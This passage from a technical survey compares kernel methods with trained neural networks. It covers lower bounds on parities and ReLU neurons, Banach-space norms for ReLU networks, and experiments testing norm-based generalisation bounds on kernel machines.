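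Kamath and colleagues also show that exact representation can require far more features than approximate representation. They describe a family of 2ⁿ classifiers on n bits for which exact representation requires a number of features exponential in n^(1/4), but a randomised feature map with about n⁴/ε features represents the family to within a classification error of ε.

The results are weaker when we count only wrong classifications. A function g that has the correct sign on every input has average margin E|g(x)| = E[g(x)f(x)], which is at most ‖g‖/√N. Its norm divided by its average margin is then at least 8,677 for the high-norm parity of 5 bits, so the margin form of the norm-based bound fails as well. That doesn't prove that a kernel classifier must make many mistakes. The strongest result Kamath and colleagues prove for classification is that any kernel needs a number of examples proportional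 to n to learn the n classifiers that each read off one of n bits, whereas a direct search needs about log n. They also explain that a much stronger result will be hard to get, because it would imply lower bounds on the size of certain two-layer circuits that complexity theorists have sought for decades.

### A single ReLU neuron

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, asked whether fixed features can represent even one neuron, r(⟨w, x⟩ + b), when the inputs are Gaussian with d coordinates. They consider a sum of p features that do not depend on the target, with coefficients uᵢ. Their theorem concerns neurons with a weight vector of length d³ and a bias of up to about 6d⁴. If the mean squared error is at most 1/50, then

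p · max|uᵢ| ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0, so either the number of features or the size of the coefficients is exponential in d.

The theorem has two versions. If each feature first applies a random linear map to the input, as an untrained network does, the bound holds for every direction of w. If the features are arbitrary, which covers the features of any kernel, the bound holds for at least one w. Both versions require that the features not be exponentially large.

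The proof combines about 6d² neurons that share a direction into a zigzag wave along that direction. Waves in different random directions are almost uncorrelated, and there are exponentially many of them, so any fixed feature has a tiny correlation with most of them. A combination of a modest number of features with modest coefficients therefore fails to match some wave, and so fails to match at least one of the neurons that make up that wave. This is the earlier counting argument with nearly orthogonal functions in place of orthogonal ones. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the restriction on the coefficients could be removed. Kamath and colleagues proved this, showing that the number of features must be exponential however large the coefficients are.

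The scale of the neuron weakens the result considerably. With a bias of order d⁴, its outputs have a mean square of order d⁸, so an error of 1/50 is extremely small in proportion. Malach and colleagues put the relative error that the theorem excludes at order 1/d⁸, which is 10⁻¹⁶ for 100 inputs. They also object that the proofs that gradient descent can learn a single neuron assume a bias of zero, while the lower bound depends on a large one. The two results together therefore do not yet show that training beats kernels. Yehudai and Shamir had noted this mismatch but believed it was not a real obstacle.

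### How high a degree a kernel can fit

A different approach gives results for a given target instead of the worst one in a family. The theorem in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) applies to inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere in d-dimensional space and any kernel whose value does not change when both inputs are rotated together. The limiting tangent kernel of a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights has this property at any depth. Convolutional networks generally have kernels without it, so the theorem does not cover them.

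If the number of examples n is below d^(ℓ+1) by a factor of at least a small power of d, no method based on such a kernel can fit any part of the target of degree above ℓ. Kernel ridge regression, which penalises the squared norm, reaches this limit once n is above d^ℓ by a similar factor, even with almost no penalty. The error therefore falls in steps as n grows, though the steps become sharp only as d goes to infinity. The table gives these steps at d = 100 for a ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and no bias, and for a cubic function of one coordinate. Errors are percentages of the target's mean square.

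| Examples, for d = 100 | Highest degree fitted | Error on the ReLU neuron | Error on x₁³ − 3x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 1 | 18% | 100% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 2 | 2.3% | 100% |
| 1 million to 100 million | 3 | 2.3% | 0% |
| 100 million to 10 billion | 4 | 0.9% | 0% |

A kernel can thus fit most of a neuron of ordinary size easily, and only the last two per cent or so is hard. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, summarise several earlier papers as showing that kernel methods need on the order of ε^(−d) examples to approximate a ReLU neuron to within ε. That rate must describe what happens as ε shrinks with d fixed. It cannot hold for moderate errors in high dimensions, where slightly more than d² examples are enough for an error of 2.3%.

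The cubic function is harder, although it depends on only one coordinate. A rotation-invariant kernel cannot favour that coordinate, and it treats all functions of pure degree 3 alike. With 100 coordinates there are 171,600 independent functions of this kind, so by the counting argument each has a norm of at least 414 when scaled to mean square 1.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the degree a model can fit rises in similar steps for networks of finite width with unlimited data. A model that trains only the output weights of N random units fits polynomials up to degree ℓ when N is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1). A model built from the gradients of the hidden weights fits one degree more, but it has d times as many parameters, so the two models fit the same degree for a given number of parameters. In simulations, the first model did no better than predicting a constant on a quadratic target at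 dimensions from 20 to 100. The second did no better than a constant on a cubic target at dimensions 30 and 50.

A network did much better on the cubic, but Ghorbani and colleagues had set its hidden weights using knowledge of the target and trained only the output layer. Their experiment shows that a good network exists, but not whether training would find it.

### Representing and learning

The network that computes a parity with five hidden units has the same limitation as evidence, because someone who knew which bits mattered chose its weights. Gradient descent has to find those bits, and the quantity that makes parities hard for kernels also makes the bits hard to find.

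With the squared loss and labels y, the average gradient at weights w is

E[f(w, x)∇f(w, x)] − E[y∇f(w, x)]

Only the second term depends on the labels. Its squared length is the energy of the label function under the tangent kernel at w. If no gradient is longer than C, the energies of the N parities add up to at most C², so for a typical parity this term has length of about C/√N or less. An estimate of the gradient from n examples has a random error of order C/√n. There are about 75 million parities of 5 bits out of 100, so the part of the gradient that identifies the parity is smaller than the random error until each estimate uses roughly that many examples. With far fewer examples, the weights change in nearly the same way whatever the parity is.

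*From Approximation to Emergence* lists parities among the standard lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms, which learn about the data only through approximate averages. Gradient descent with noisy gradients behaves like such an algorithm. The limit does not apply to every form of gradient training. Malach and colleagues cite a universality theorem by Abbe and Sandon for stochastic gradient descent in other regimes. But uniform sparse parities show only that a network can represent functions that both kernels and trained networks struggle to learn, not that trained networks do better than kernels.

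Malach and colleagues consider a network whose output starts at zero. They prove that if gradient descent succeeds with gradients of accuracy τ, then some function of moderate norm in the initial tangent kernel's space removes at least a fraction τ²/C² of the error of always predicting zero. Otherwise, the initial gradient could be shorter than τ, which makes it indistinguishable from zero, and training could stay where it started. With gradients estimated from 10,000 examples, this fraction is about 0.01%. So the tangent kernel must do better than always predicting zero, but the improvement can be very small even when the network ends up with no error.

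### Tasks on which training beats every kernel

Malach and colleagues construct such a task by making the parity slightly easier to find. They draw a fraction α of the inputs from a distribution in which each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time, and the rest from the uniform distribution. For a parity of k bits, each relevant bit has a correlation of α/2^(k−1) with the label, and each irrelevant bit has a quarter of that.

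The network initially acts as a linear function of the bits. A single large gradient step moves the weights of the relevant bits to 4/m and those of the others to 1/m, where m is the number of bits. A fixed part of the network then outputs the product of the bits whose weights exceed a threshold between these two values, and the error is zero.

No fixed kernel can do the same. The dimension count applies as before on the uniform inputs, so the average error with n examples is at least (1 − α)(1 − n/N). For 100 bits, k = 5 and α = 0.1, about two million examples are enough to tell the relevant bits from the others by their correlations, but every fixed kernel trained on that many still has an average error of at least 0.87. The advantage comes from using a weak signal twice, first to select the bits and then to combine them in a way that the signal does not reveal.

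The network is artificial because it has a built-in component for computing parities. Malach and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary network with 128 hidden ReLU units on parities of 7 bits out of 128, a family of about 95 billion functions. With the standard optimiser Adam, the network learned the parity when some of the inputs were biased, while no kernel with as many features as the network's tangent kernel could do much better than chance.

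An earlier result, in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), relies on a similar two-step mechanism. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input, can be trained by stochastic gradient descent to learn a class of functions that includes three-layer residual networks with smooth activations. For some functions in this class, every kernel method does worse with the same number of examples. In the example that Malach and colleagues describe, the network has several outputs, each equal to one of the relevant bits plus ε^(1/4) times the parity of all the relevant bits. The bits are easy to learn and reveal which inputs matter, after which the network can learn the parity. A kernel whose number of features is polynomial in the number of bits learns the bits but not the parity, so its error is above √ε, while the network's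 is below ε. If ε is 0.0001, the kernel's error is above 0.01 and the network's is below 0.0001. The result covers all kernels of that size, but the kernel's error is also small and goes to zero along with the network's.

Malach and colleagues found that in all but one of the earlier separations between networks and kernels they reviewed, the kernel's error also goes to zero whenever the network's does, but more slowly. In all of them, the kernel's error is at least a fifth lower than the error of always predicting zero.

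The gap can be larger when the network's output does not start at zero. In another construction, a small fraction of the inputs are a fixed pattern that marks the relevant bits, but the labels of these inputs are random. A network whose output starts at −1 picks up the pattern in its first step, because its outputs are too low on average and the correction depends on the inputs. Its error after training approaches zero as the fraction of these inputs shrinks. The tangent kernel at the starting weights does no better than guessing, and any fixed kernel has at most an exponentially small advantage unless its dimension and norm are both exponentially large. No polynomial-size network whose output starts at zero can solve this task with gradients of polynomial accuracy, so mirrored initialisation can prevent a network from learning something it could otherwise learn.

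### Functions of a few hidden directions

Parities and the cubic in the table belong to a wider class of targets that depend on the input only through a few directions. Another example is g(⟨u, x⟩) for an unknown unit vector u. Ghorbani and colleagues show that if the number of directions stays fixed as d grows, and g is smooth, bounded and not a polynomial, the error of random-feature and tangent models of polynomial width stays above zero. A network with a fixed number of units can approximate the same target as closely as desired.

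At the time, they knew of no general proof that gradient descent finds such a network, although they expected one for some choices of g. For a single neuron, they cited a proof by Mei, Bai and Montanari that gradient descent on a one-neuron model learns the target efficiently. Together with their own bound, this proof separates training from rotation-invariant kernels for neurons of ordinary size, which the result with large biases had not done.

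More recent work has narrowed the gap between representing these targets and learning them. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025), which studies how gradient descent learns high-dimensional hierarchical functions, cites a result that networks learn low-dimensional polynomials from close to the information-theoretic minimum number of examples. That minimum is of order d, because an unknown direction has about d free coordinates. For the cubic at d = 100, a network would need hundreds of examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, while a rotation-invariant kernel would need roughly a million.

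These targets are stronger evidence against a kernel explanation than uniform parities are, because networks can learn the targets' structure through training as well as represent it. These targets are also more plausible models of real tasks, where many measured quantities may be irrelevant to the label.

### Whether natural tasks look like this

The counting argument shows that a fixed kernel fails on some member of a large family, but it does not identify which one, and a practitioner usually cares about one task. A kernel could be poor for almost all of 75 million parities and still be excellent for distinguishing cats from dogs. Only the results for rotation-invariant kernels apply to each target separately, and they assume evenly spread inputs.

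Parities are also unusually rough, because flipping any relevant bit reverses the label, whereas changing one pixel rarely changes what a photograph shows. Arora and colleagues found that the labels of real images lie mostly along the tangent kernel's largest eigenvectors, unlike those of a parity. Malach and colleagues describe their tasks as artificially extreme but believe the tasks capture real ways in which gradient descent is more powerful than kernels.

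The distribution of the inputs also matters. The norm of 8,677 is for a parity on all possible strings of 100 bits. Suppose that in the data the five relevant bits always agree. The parity then equals any one of them on every input that occurs, and the space of the simple kernel ⟨x, x′⟩/100 contains a function with norm below 5 that matches it on those inputs. Strong regularities in natural data could similarly allow a function with small norm to match the target on the inputs that occur, even if matching it on all possible inputs requires a very large norm.

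Ghorbani and colleagues also suggest that when inputs lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than coordinates, the performance of random-feature methods might depend on the subspace's dimension instead. If so, the steps in the table would shift substantially. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST and all 784 pixel dimensions, a rotation-invariant kernel could fit only the linear part of the target, since 784² is about 615,000. If the images effectively varied in 15 dimensions, the same number of examples would be enough for degree 4.

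## Banach norms as an alternative

A network with five hidden units and modest weights can compute any parity of five bits, yet every fixed kernel gives some of these parities a norm in the thousands. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, theorists know exactly which norm is small when the weights are small. It isn't the norm of any RKHS, but it supports a theory of generalisation similar to the one for RKHS norms.

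### The cost of a function

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, asked what weight decay's penalty on the squared weights means for the function that the network computes. Take a network

f(x) = Σ aᵢ r(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − bᵢ) + c

where r is the ReLU function, and charge it ½Σ(aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖²), leaving the biases free. Multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by t and dividing aᵢ by t does not change the function, but it changes the unit's charge to ½(aᵢ²/t² + t²‖wᵢ‖²). This is smallest when the two terms are equal, and the charge is then |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖. A unit with a = 1 and ‖w‖ = 4, for example, has a charge of 8.5, which falls to 4 when both are rescaled to 2.

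The cost of a function is therefore the smallest possible total

Σ |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖

over all networks that represent it, however wide. If no finite network represents the function exactly, its cost is the lowest limit among networks that approach it. The functions with finite cost form what researchers call a variation space or a Barron space, depending on details such as how they measure the biases.

Savarese and colleagues proved that, for networks with a single input, the cost is the larger of ∫|f″(x)|dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|. The first quantity is the total absolute change in slope. A tent of height 1 that slopes down to zero at a distance ε on either side has slope changes of size 1/ε, 2/ε and 1/ε, so its cost is 4/ε. The second quantity accounts for functions such as f(x) = x, whose slope never changes. Representing this function still takes two units, r(x) − r(−x), at a cost of 2.

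Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the result to d inputs. They let the network add a linear function at no charge, so that only kinks count, and called the resulting cost the R-norm. The Laplacian of a ReLU unit (the sum of its second derivatives) is zero except on the flat boundary where the unit switches on. In an infinitely wide network, the Laplacian at x therefore adds up the weights of all the units whose boundaries pass through x. Recovering the individual weights from these totals requires the Radon transform, which is also the basis of CT scanning. It integrates f over every flat slice ⟨w, x⟩ = b, where w has length 1. For smooth, integrable functions and odd d,

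‖f‖_R = γ ∫∫ |∂^(d+1) Rf(w, b)/∂b^(d+1)| dw db

where Rf is the Radon transform and γ = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)). With one input, this is the total change in slope again.

A ReLU unit with weights of length 1 has Banach norm 1 in any number of dimensions, although it lies outside the tangent kernel's space when the inputs vary in two or more dimensions. The tent has norm 4/ε in any number of dimensions if it varies along a single direction. A bump confined in every direction has a much larger norm. Ongie and colleagues calculate that one smooth bump of radius ε has norm about 46/ε in three dimensions, and their formula for smoother bumps gives a norm between 10,706 and 21,412 for radius 1 in 101 dimensions. The norm is thus small for functions that bend along few directions, even if they bend sharply.

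The sine neuron with weights of length 10 has a Banach norm of about 123 on the unit ball, compared with a norm of 380,000 in the geometric-series kernel. Every parity of five bits out of 100 has a Banach norm of at most 20, or at most 200 if we rescale the inputs to length 1.

### Why no kernel gives this cost

In any space with an inner product, and so in any RKHS, the parallelogram law holds:

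‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖²

Ongie and colleagues test the parallelogram law on two ReLU neurons without biases, whose unit weight vectors point in different but not opposite directions. Each neuron has R-norm 1. Their kinks lie on different boundaries and cannot cancel, so the sum and the difference both have R-norm 2. The left side of the law is then 8 and the right side is 4. The law fails, so no kernel has the R-norm as its RKHS norm.

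An RKHS norm cannot even stay within a constant factor of the R-norm. If we add m such neurons with different boundaries and random signs, the R-norm of the sum is m whatever the signs are. In an RKHS, the cross terms cancel on average, so the typical norm of the sum is √m times that of one neuron. The ratio of the two norms must therefore vary by a factor of at least √m, which is 100 for 10,000 neurons.

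The minimum-norm interpolant in an RKHS is unique and linear in the labels, and solving a system of linear equations gives its coefficients. These properties depend on the inner product, and none of them holds in general for the interpolating network with the smallest Banach norm.

Savarese and colleagues prove that, with one input, joining neighbouring data points with straight lines gives the smallest possible norm, provided the slopes beyond the end points are suitable. Other functions may have the same norm. For example, if the data points are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the slope has to rise from 0 to 2, so the norm is at least 2. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the function can follow a straight line, follow the curve (x − 1)², or stay at zero until x = 1.5 and then rise with slope 2. All three functions have norm 2, but they predict 0.5, 0.25 and 0 at x = 1.5. A small norm therefore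 does not determine which of these functions training will produce.

### Adding squares or absolute values

Write an infinitely wide network as an integral over neurons,

f(x) = ∫ ρ(x, θ) p(θ) dθ

where ρ(x, θ) is the output of a neuron with weights θ and p(θ) is the output weight it receives. Bartolucci and colleagues compare two ways to measure f. The L2 norm, (∫p²)^½, gives an RKHS with kernel K(x, x′) = ∫ρ(x, θ)ρ(x′, θ)dθ. The L1 norm, ∫|p|, gives a larger space without an inner product. (If several choices of p give the same f, the norm is the smallest value among them.)

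Suppose the possible neurons are divided into 10,000 groups, each of size 1/10,000. Spreading an output weight of 1 evenly over them makes p = 1 everywhere, so both the L1 and L2 norms are 1. Putting all the weight in one group makes p = 10,000 there and 0 elsewhere, so the L1 norm is still 1 but the L2 norm is 100. As the groups shrink towards single neurons, the L2 norm grows without limit. This is why a kernel method with random hidden units has difficulty approximating one well-chosen neuron, while a network that trains its hidden units can move them to where they are needed.

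Changing the kernel to suit the function removes the difference between the L1 and L2 norms. If we draw neurons from a distribution π instead of uniformly, each π defines its own kernel and its own RKHS. Heeringa, Spek and Brune (2025) note in *Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains* that the Barron space is the union of all these RKHSs. If π draws each neuron in proportion to |p(θ)|, the L2 norm equals the L1 norm. A function's Barron norm is therefore its smallest RKHS norm over all kernels built from neurons of unit weight length.

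So a network with small weights has a small norm in an RKHS chosen to suit the function. The generalisation bound still holds despite this choice, unlike with the one-function kernel, because every kernel allowed here must be a mixture of single neurons, which are a limited class.

### Reproducing kernel Banach spaces

A Banach space is a complete vector space with a norm, but not necessarily an inner product. It is a reproducing kernel Banach space if its elements are functions and, for every input x, there is a constant C_x such that

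|f(x)| ≤ C_x ‖f‖

for every f in the space. Functions that are close in norm then have similar values at each input. The kernel in such a space need not be symmetric or compare two inputs. For networks, it is a function of an input and a set of weights, which is the neuron itself, usually multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the weights grow.

Bartolucci and colleagues prove a representer theorem for these spaces. If we minimise the average loss on N examples plus the norm, some solution is a network with at most N neurons. The theorem requires a convex loss that grows without limit as the prediction does. N neurons are enough because single neurons are the corners of the set of output weights with L1 norm at most 1, and a combination of N corners can satisfy the N conditions that the data impose.

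For the Banach norm, the theorem shows that infinite width is unnecessary. With 60,000 training examples, for instance, 60,000 hidden units are enough. But the theorem does not identify those units, and finding their weights is still a non-convex problem. In an RKHS, by contrast, the best fit is a combination of the functions k(xᵢ, ·), where the xᵢ are the known training inputs.

### Comparison with the Gaussian kernel

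The Banach space contains functions that many kernels' RKHSs exclude, but it does not contain every kernel's RKHS. *A Gap Between the Gaussian RKHS and Neural Networks* (Kumar, Parhi and Belkin, 2025) examines the Gaussian kernel. On a bounded region with a reasonably regular boundary, the Banach space contains the whole Gaussian RKHS, because functions in that RKHS are infinitely differentiable. The Gaussian RKHS is strictly smaller, since it excludes a single ReLU neuron, which has a kink but still belongs to the Banach space.

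This inclusion fails on the whole of d-dimensional space for odd d. Kumar and colleagues place Gaussian bumps at an infinite sequence of widely separated centres and give the n-th bump the coefficient 1/n. Distant bumps are nearly orthogonal in the RKHS, so the squared RKHS norm is close to Σ1/n², or about 1.64. The network cost instead grows in proportion to Σ1/n, which is infinite. They prove this by finding a cone of directions along which the projected centres stay far apart, so the contributions of different bumps cannot cancel.

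Real data occupy a bounded region, which can hold only a limited number of separate bumps. The divergence is also slow, since the first million coefficients add up to only 14.4. But the effect still occurs in a milder form. Ten thousand isolated bumps with coefficients of 0.01 have a combined kernel norm of about 1, while their coefficients add up to 100. A target made of many unrelated local features may therefore suit a Gaussian kernel better than it suits the network norm. This result concerns only norms, and a network could still approximate such a target on any bounded region.

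### Generalisation rates

The norm-based bound has a counterpart for the network cost. The proof again bounds how well a function of cost at most B can correlate with random signs. Such a function is a weighted combination of neurons in which the absolute values of the weights sum to at most B, so its correlation is at most B times that of the best single neuron. The best single neuron's correlation is of order 1/√n, so the bound is of order B/√n and does not depend on the width.

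Liu and colleagues (2024) give a version for inputs whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. They measure each neuron's incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values and call the total the path norm. For functions of path norm at most R, the Gaussian complexity, which uses normally distributed numbers instead of random signs, is at most ε once the number of examples n exceeds 8R² ln d/ε², where d is the number of input coordinates. This threshold grows only logarithmically with d. With R = 10, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, it is about 370,000 examples.

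They also prove a faster rate for the squared error when the target itself has bounded norm. If training finds a suitable global minimum of the penalised loss and the network is wide enough, the error shrinks like

n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2))

They contrast this with a lower bound of order n^(−1/d) for kernel methods on the same class of targets. At d = 100, halving the error takes four times as much data at the first rate and about 10³⁰ times as much at the second. Like the similar rate for a single ReLU neuron, the lower bound does not rule out a kernel reaching a moderate error quickly. The upper bound also includes a factor of d², and at d = 100 the faster rate needs about 80 million examples to cancel it, even ignoring the other constants.

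To test the theory, Liu and colleagues needed the true global minimum, which they found by rewriting the training problem as a convex one, with separate variables for each set of examples on which a neuron can be active. This is feasible only for very small or low-rank data. For 100 examples with ten independent input coordinates, their formula gives about 8 × 10¹⁶ variables.

On a synthetic task with three inputs and a single ReLU neuron as the target, the method's error fell at the same rate as that of kernel regression with the tangent kernel. On a breast-cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 inputs, the method reached a much lower test error than the tangent kernel, whose error fell only slightly with more data. But the method was slow and unstable, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it beats ordinary gradient training. The results support the choice of norm, but they do not show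 that ordinary gradient training minimises that norm.

### Deeper networks

The norm for one hidden layer is a poor measure of deeper networks. Ongie and colleagues give the example of a pyramid, f(x) = r(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), which has infinite norm with one hidden layer. A network with two hidden layers can represent it with five ReLU units, four in the first layer to compute |x₁| + |x₂| and one in the second to apply r. Networks with one hidden layer can approximate the pyramid, but Ongie and colleagues leave open how quickly the norm grows as the approximation improves.

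Constructing a norm for deep networks has proved difficult. Heeringa and colleagues review several attempts. Some build each layer's space from the previous one, but guarantee only a solution with up to N^ℓ neurons in layer ℓ for N examples. With 1,000 examples, that is up to a billion neurons in the third layer. Others compose functions from several spaces, but the resulting set is no longer a normed vector space.

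Their own method composes the kernels instead. A unit in the second layer applies the activation function to any function from the first layer's space, a unit in the third does the same with the second layer's space, and so on. The resulting reproducing kernel Banach space contains every deep network of the given depth. On N data points, every function in the space coincides with a deep network that has at most N units per hidden layer. This shows which functions belong to the space, but not that trained networks have small norms there.

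de la Higuera, Herrera and Velasco (2026), in *Featured Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Learning and Neural Networks*, treat a complete network of fixed architecture as a single building block. They multiply its output by a factor ξ(θ) that shrinks as the weights θ grow, and define the space through weighted sums of such networks. In their worked example ξ is 1/max(1, ‖θ‖³), so one network's norm is at most max(1, ‖θ‖³). A different ξ would give a different norm. The best fit may also be a sum of several networks, which the original architecture might be unable to represent. De la Higuera and colleagues explicitly leave training dynamics and generalisation bounds to later work.

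### Whether training finds low-cost functions

Savarese and colleagues show that if a network with one hidden layer has more units than there are training examples, any global minimum of its loss with weight decay also minimises the loss plus the cost over all functions. They trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on ten points with one input, using a very small penalty. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost of 4.35, although they learned visibly different functions.

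Gradient descent may not reach a global minimum on harder problems. Minimising the cost is computationally hard in general, and Liu and colleagues cite a result that standard gradient descent cannot avoid exponential dependence on dimension for all targets in the Barron space. Uniform parities, for example, have low cost but are hard to find by gradient training.

Without weight decay, the norm that training controls depends on the training regime. Bartolucci and colleagues cite work suggesting that gradient descent may control the Banach norm implicitly. In the kernel regime, however, gradient descent minimises the Euclidean distance the weights move, which corresponds to an RKHS norm.

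The random starting function is another obstacle. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, 10,000 hidden units, starting weights of variance 1 and an output factor of 1/√m, where m is the width. Its R-norm is about 2,200 and grows like √m. No network with a smaller norm computes the same function, because Ongie and colleagues' formula gives the exact R-norm when all the units have different boundaries. Kernel-regime training changes each weight only slightly, so the norm stays near this value. Even with 60,000 examples, a bound of order B/√n is about 9 before constants, so it gives no guarantee. With the mean-field factor 1/m, the starting R-norm is about 22 at any width, so it remains meaningful in the limit where hidden units can learn features.

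The path norm measured from the starting weights, described earlier, avoids much of this excess, but it measures what training changed rather than the norm of the function the network computes.

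## Tests of norm-based bounds on kernel machines

The RKHS norm of a trained network is hard to determine and may be infinite. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of the functions k(xᵢ, ·), so its function is always in the space and its norm is finite and easy to compute. If small norms explain why models that fit their training data exactly can generalise, the explanation should at least hold for kernel machines. In experiments, however, their norms are usually too large for the bound to be informative, and they often grow while the test error falls.

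### Random labels

An experiment on neural networks prompted much of this work. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones, using the same settings. An Inception network with 1.6 million weights fitted all 50,000 training images both times. Without weight decay or data augmentation, its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

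A bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of weights and the training procedure must give the same value for true and random labels, so that value must be at least the gap on random labels, about 90 percentage points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that networks do not have a simple model class, even counting only the functions that training effectively reaches. According to the online retrospective *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the random-label result destroyed theorists' optimism at the time about generalisation bounds.

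It does not rule out every bound, though. In *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, Bartlett and Long (2020) point out that Zhang and colleagues considered a fixed class of functions. A bound that depends on the learned function can take different values for true and random labels. Experiments by Arora and colleagues showed that the norm-based bound does.

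Zhang and colleagues also compared norms directly, by fitting the MNIST labels exactly with a kernel and no regularisation. The minimum-norm interpolant had a norm of about 220 and misclassified 1.2% of the test images. When they first applied a Gabor wavelet transform, which picks out edges at different scales and angles, the error fell to 0.6% but the norm rose to 390. If the kernel was Gaussian, so that k(x, x) = 1 in both cases, the main term of the norm-based bound rises from 1.8 to 3.2. A theory of generalisation should help us choose between kernels, but here the kernel with the smaller norm had the higher test error. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single comparison.

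### Kernel machines that fit noise

In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) made the comparison systematically by training kernel machines on six real datasets: MNIST, greyscale CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN), speech sounds (TIMIT), speech in background noise (HINT-S) and newsgroup posts. For each dataset, they computed the exact fit to the training data. They also trained iteratively and recorded the test error after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 passes through the data. The table gives test classification errors in per cent.

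| Data | Gaussian, exact fit | Gaussian, best of the five stops | Laplace, exact fit | Laplace, best of the five stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.56 | 50.74 | 48.75 | 48.79 |
| SVHN | 24.30 | 23.82 | 23.54 | 23.47 |
| TIMIT | 36.61 | 36.56 | 36.51 | 36.50 |
| HINT-S | 13.67 | 13.10 | 12.65 | 12.67 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 38.75 | 36.15 | 33.95 | 34.20 |

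Stopping early gained 2.6 points for the Gaussian kernel on the newsgroup posts and less than one point everywhere else. Even these gains overstate the benefit of early stopping, because the best stopping point was chosen by its test error.

Because real labels may contain little noise, Belkin and colleagues randomised some of them. With 15,000 MNIST images and 10% of the labels randomised, the best possible error is about 9%, since a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance. Kernel machines that fit the training labels exactly had errors of 12.16% with the Gaussian kernel and 11.41% with the Laplace kernel. Copying the label of the nearest training image, which also fits the noise exactly, gave an error of 21.21%. The kernel machines still did well above chance with 80% of the labels randomised.

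The lowest possible error is known for two synthetic datasets with 50 input coordinates, so the norm can be compared with it. In one, a single coordinate separates the two classes almost perfectly. Randomising 1% of the labels multiplied the norm by more than ten, yet the test error stayed close to the lowest possible. In the other, the classes overlap so much that no classifier can have an error below about 15.9%. Extra noise barely changed the norm there, and the exact fit stayed within five percentage points of the lowest possible error. Real data behaved similarly: 1% label noise sharply increased the norm on MNIST, where the labels are clean, while 10% made little difference on TIMIT, where the labels are already ambiguous.

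Belkin and colleagues also proved that such norms have to grow. If the labels are noisy and a function fits them with a fixed margin, then with high probability its norm in the Gaussian kernel's space is at least

A·exp(B·n^(1/d))

for positive constants A and B. The proof runs a generalisation bound in reverse. In a ball of radius R, training and test loss stay close as long as the ball's capacity, which is at most of order (log R)^d, is small compared with n. A function that fits noisy labels has zero training loss but a substantial test loss, so it cannot be in such a ball. For the ball to contain it, (log R)^d must be at least of order n, and solving for R gives the exponential. Most bounds for kernel methods grow like a power of the norm, so they diverge as the data increase.

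This growth is slow in high dimensions. With d = 50, n^(1/d) rises only from 1.15 at a thousand examples to 1.32 at a million. For realistic sample sizes, the measured norms are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

### Laplace and tangent kernels

The theorem covers smooth kernels such as the Gaussian. The Laplace kernel and the ReLU tangent kernel have much larger RKHSs, in which noise is easier to fit. In experiments by Belkin and colleagues, the Laplace kernel took 7 passes through MNIST to fit random labels and 4 to fit the true ones. The Gaussian kernel took 873 passes for the random labels and 20 for the true ones. ReLU networks fit noise about as easily as the Laplace kernel does, as one might expect given that the Laplace and ReLU tangent kernels have the same RKHS. But the Gaussian and Laplace kernels had similar test errors, so how easily a kernel fits noise seems to have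 little to do with how well it generalises.

Label noise still makes the norm-based bound too loose to be useful for these kernels. Suppose k(x, x) = 1 and we randomise 10% of two-class labels. Each label then has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 around its mean. By the earlier argument for coin-flip labels, the squared norm of the interpolant is on average at least 0.19n. The main term of the bound, 2B/√n, is therefore about 0.87 or more at every sample size, while the best possible error is 0.05.

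For the Laplace and tangent kernels, whose eigenvalues shrink like i^(−(d+1)/d), a rough estimate of the squared norm is n^((d+1)/d), so the bound grows like n^(1/(2d)). In 15 dimensions, ten times as much data would make the bound 8% larger. More data therefore never improves the bound, although the growth is much slower than exponential.

### How accurate a bound would have to be

Belkin turned the noise experiments into a general argument. If coin flips replace 80% of the labels in a two-class problem with clean labels, in both the training and test data, half of the flips agree with the original label. Even a perfect rule then has an error of 0.4, while guessing has an error of 0.5. A kernel machine that fits the training labels exactly has no training error, so its generalisation gap equals its test error.

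A bound on that gap must be at least 0.4 to be correct and below 0.5 to be useful, so it must be accurate to within a factor of 1.25. General bounds usually contain much larger constants, and often logarithmic factors. The right value also depends on the amount of noise, and Belkin doubts that an ordinary measure of capacity could reflect that.

The argument weakens as label noise decreases. If a fraction q of the labels is random, the allowed factor is 1/q, which is 10 at 10% noise. The argument does not apply to clean labels, and a target of small norm would still give a useful guarantee in that case.

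### Uniform convergence

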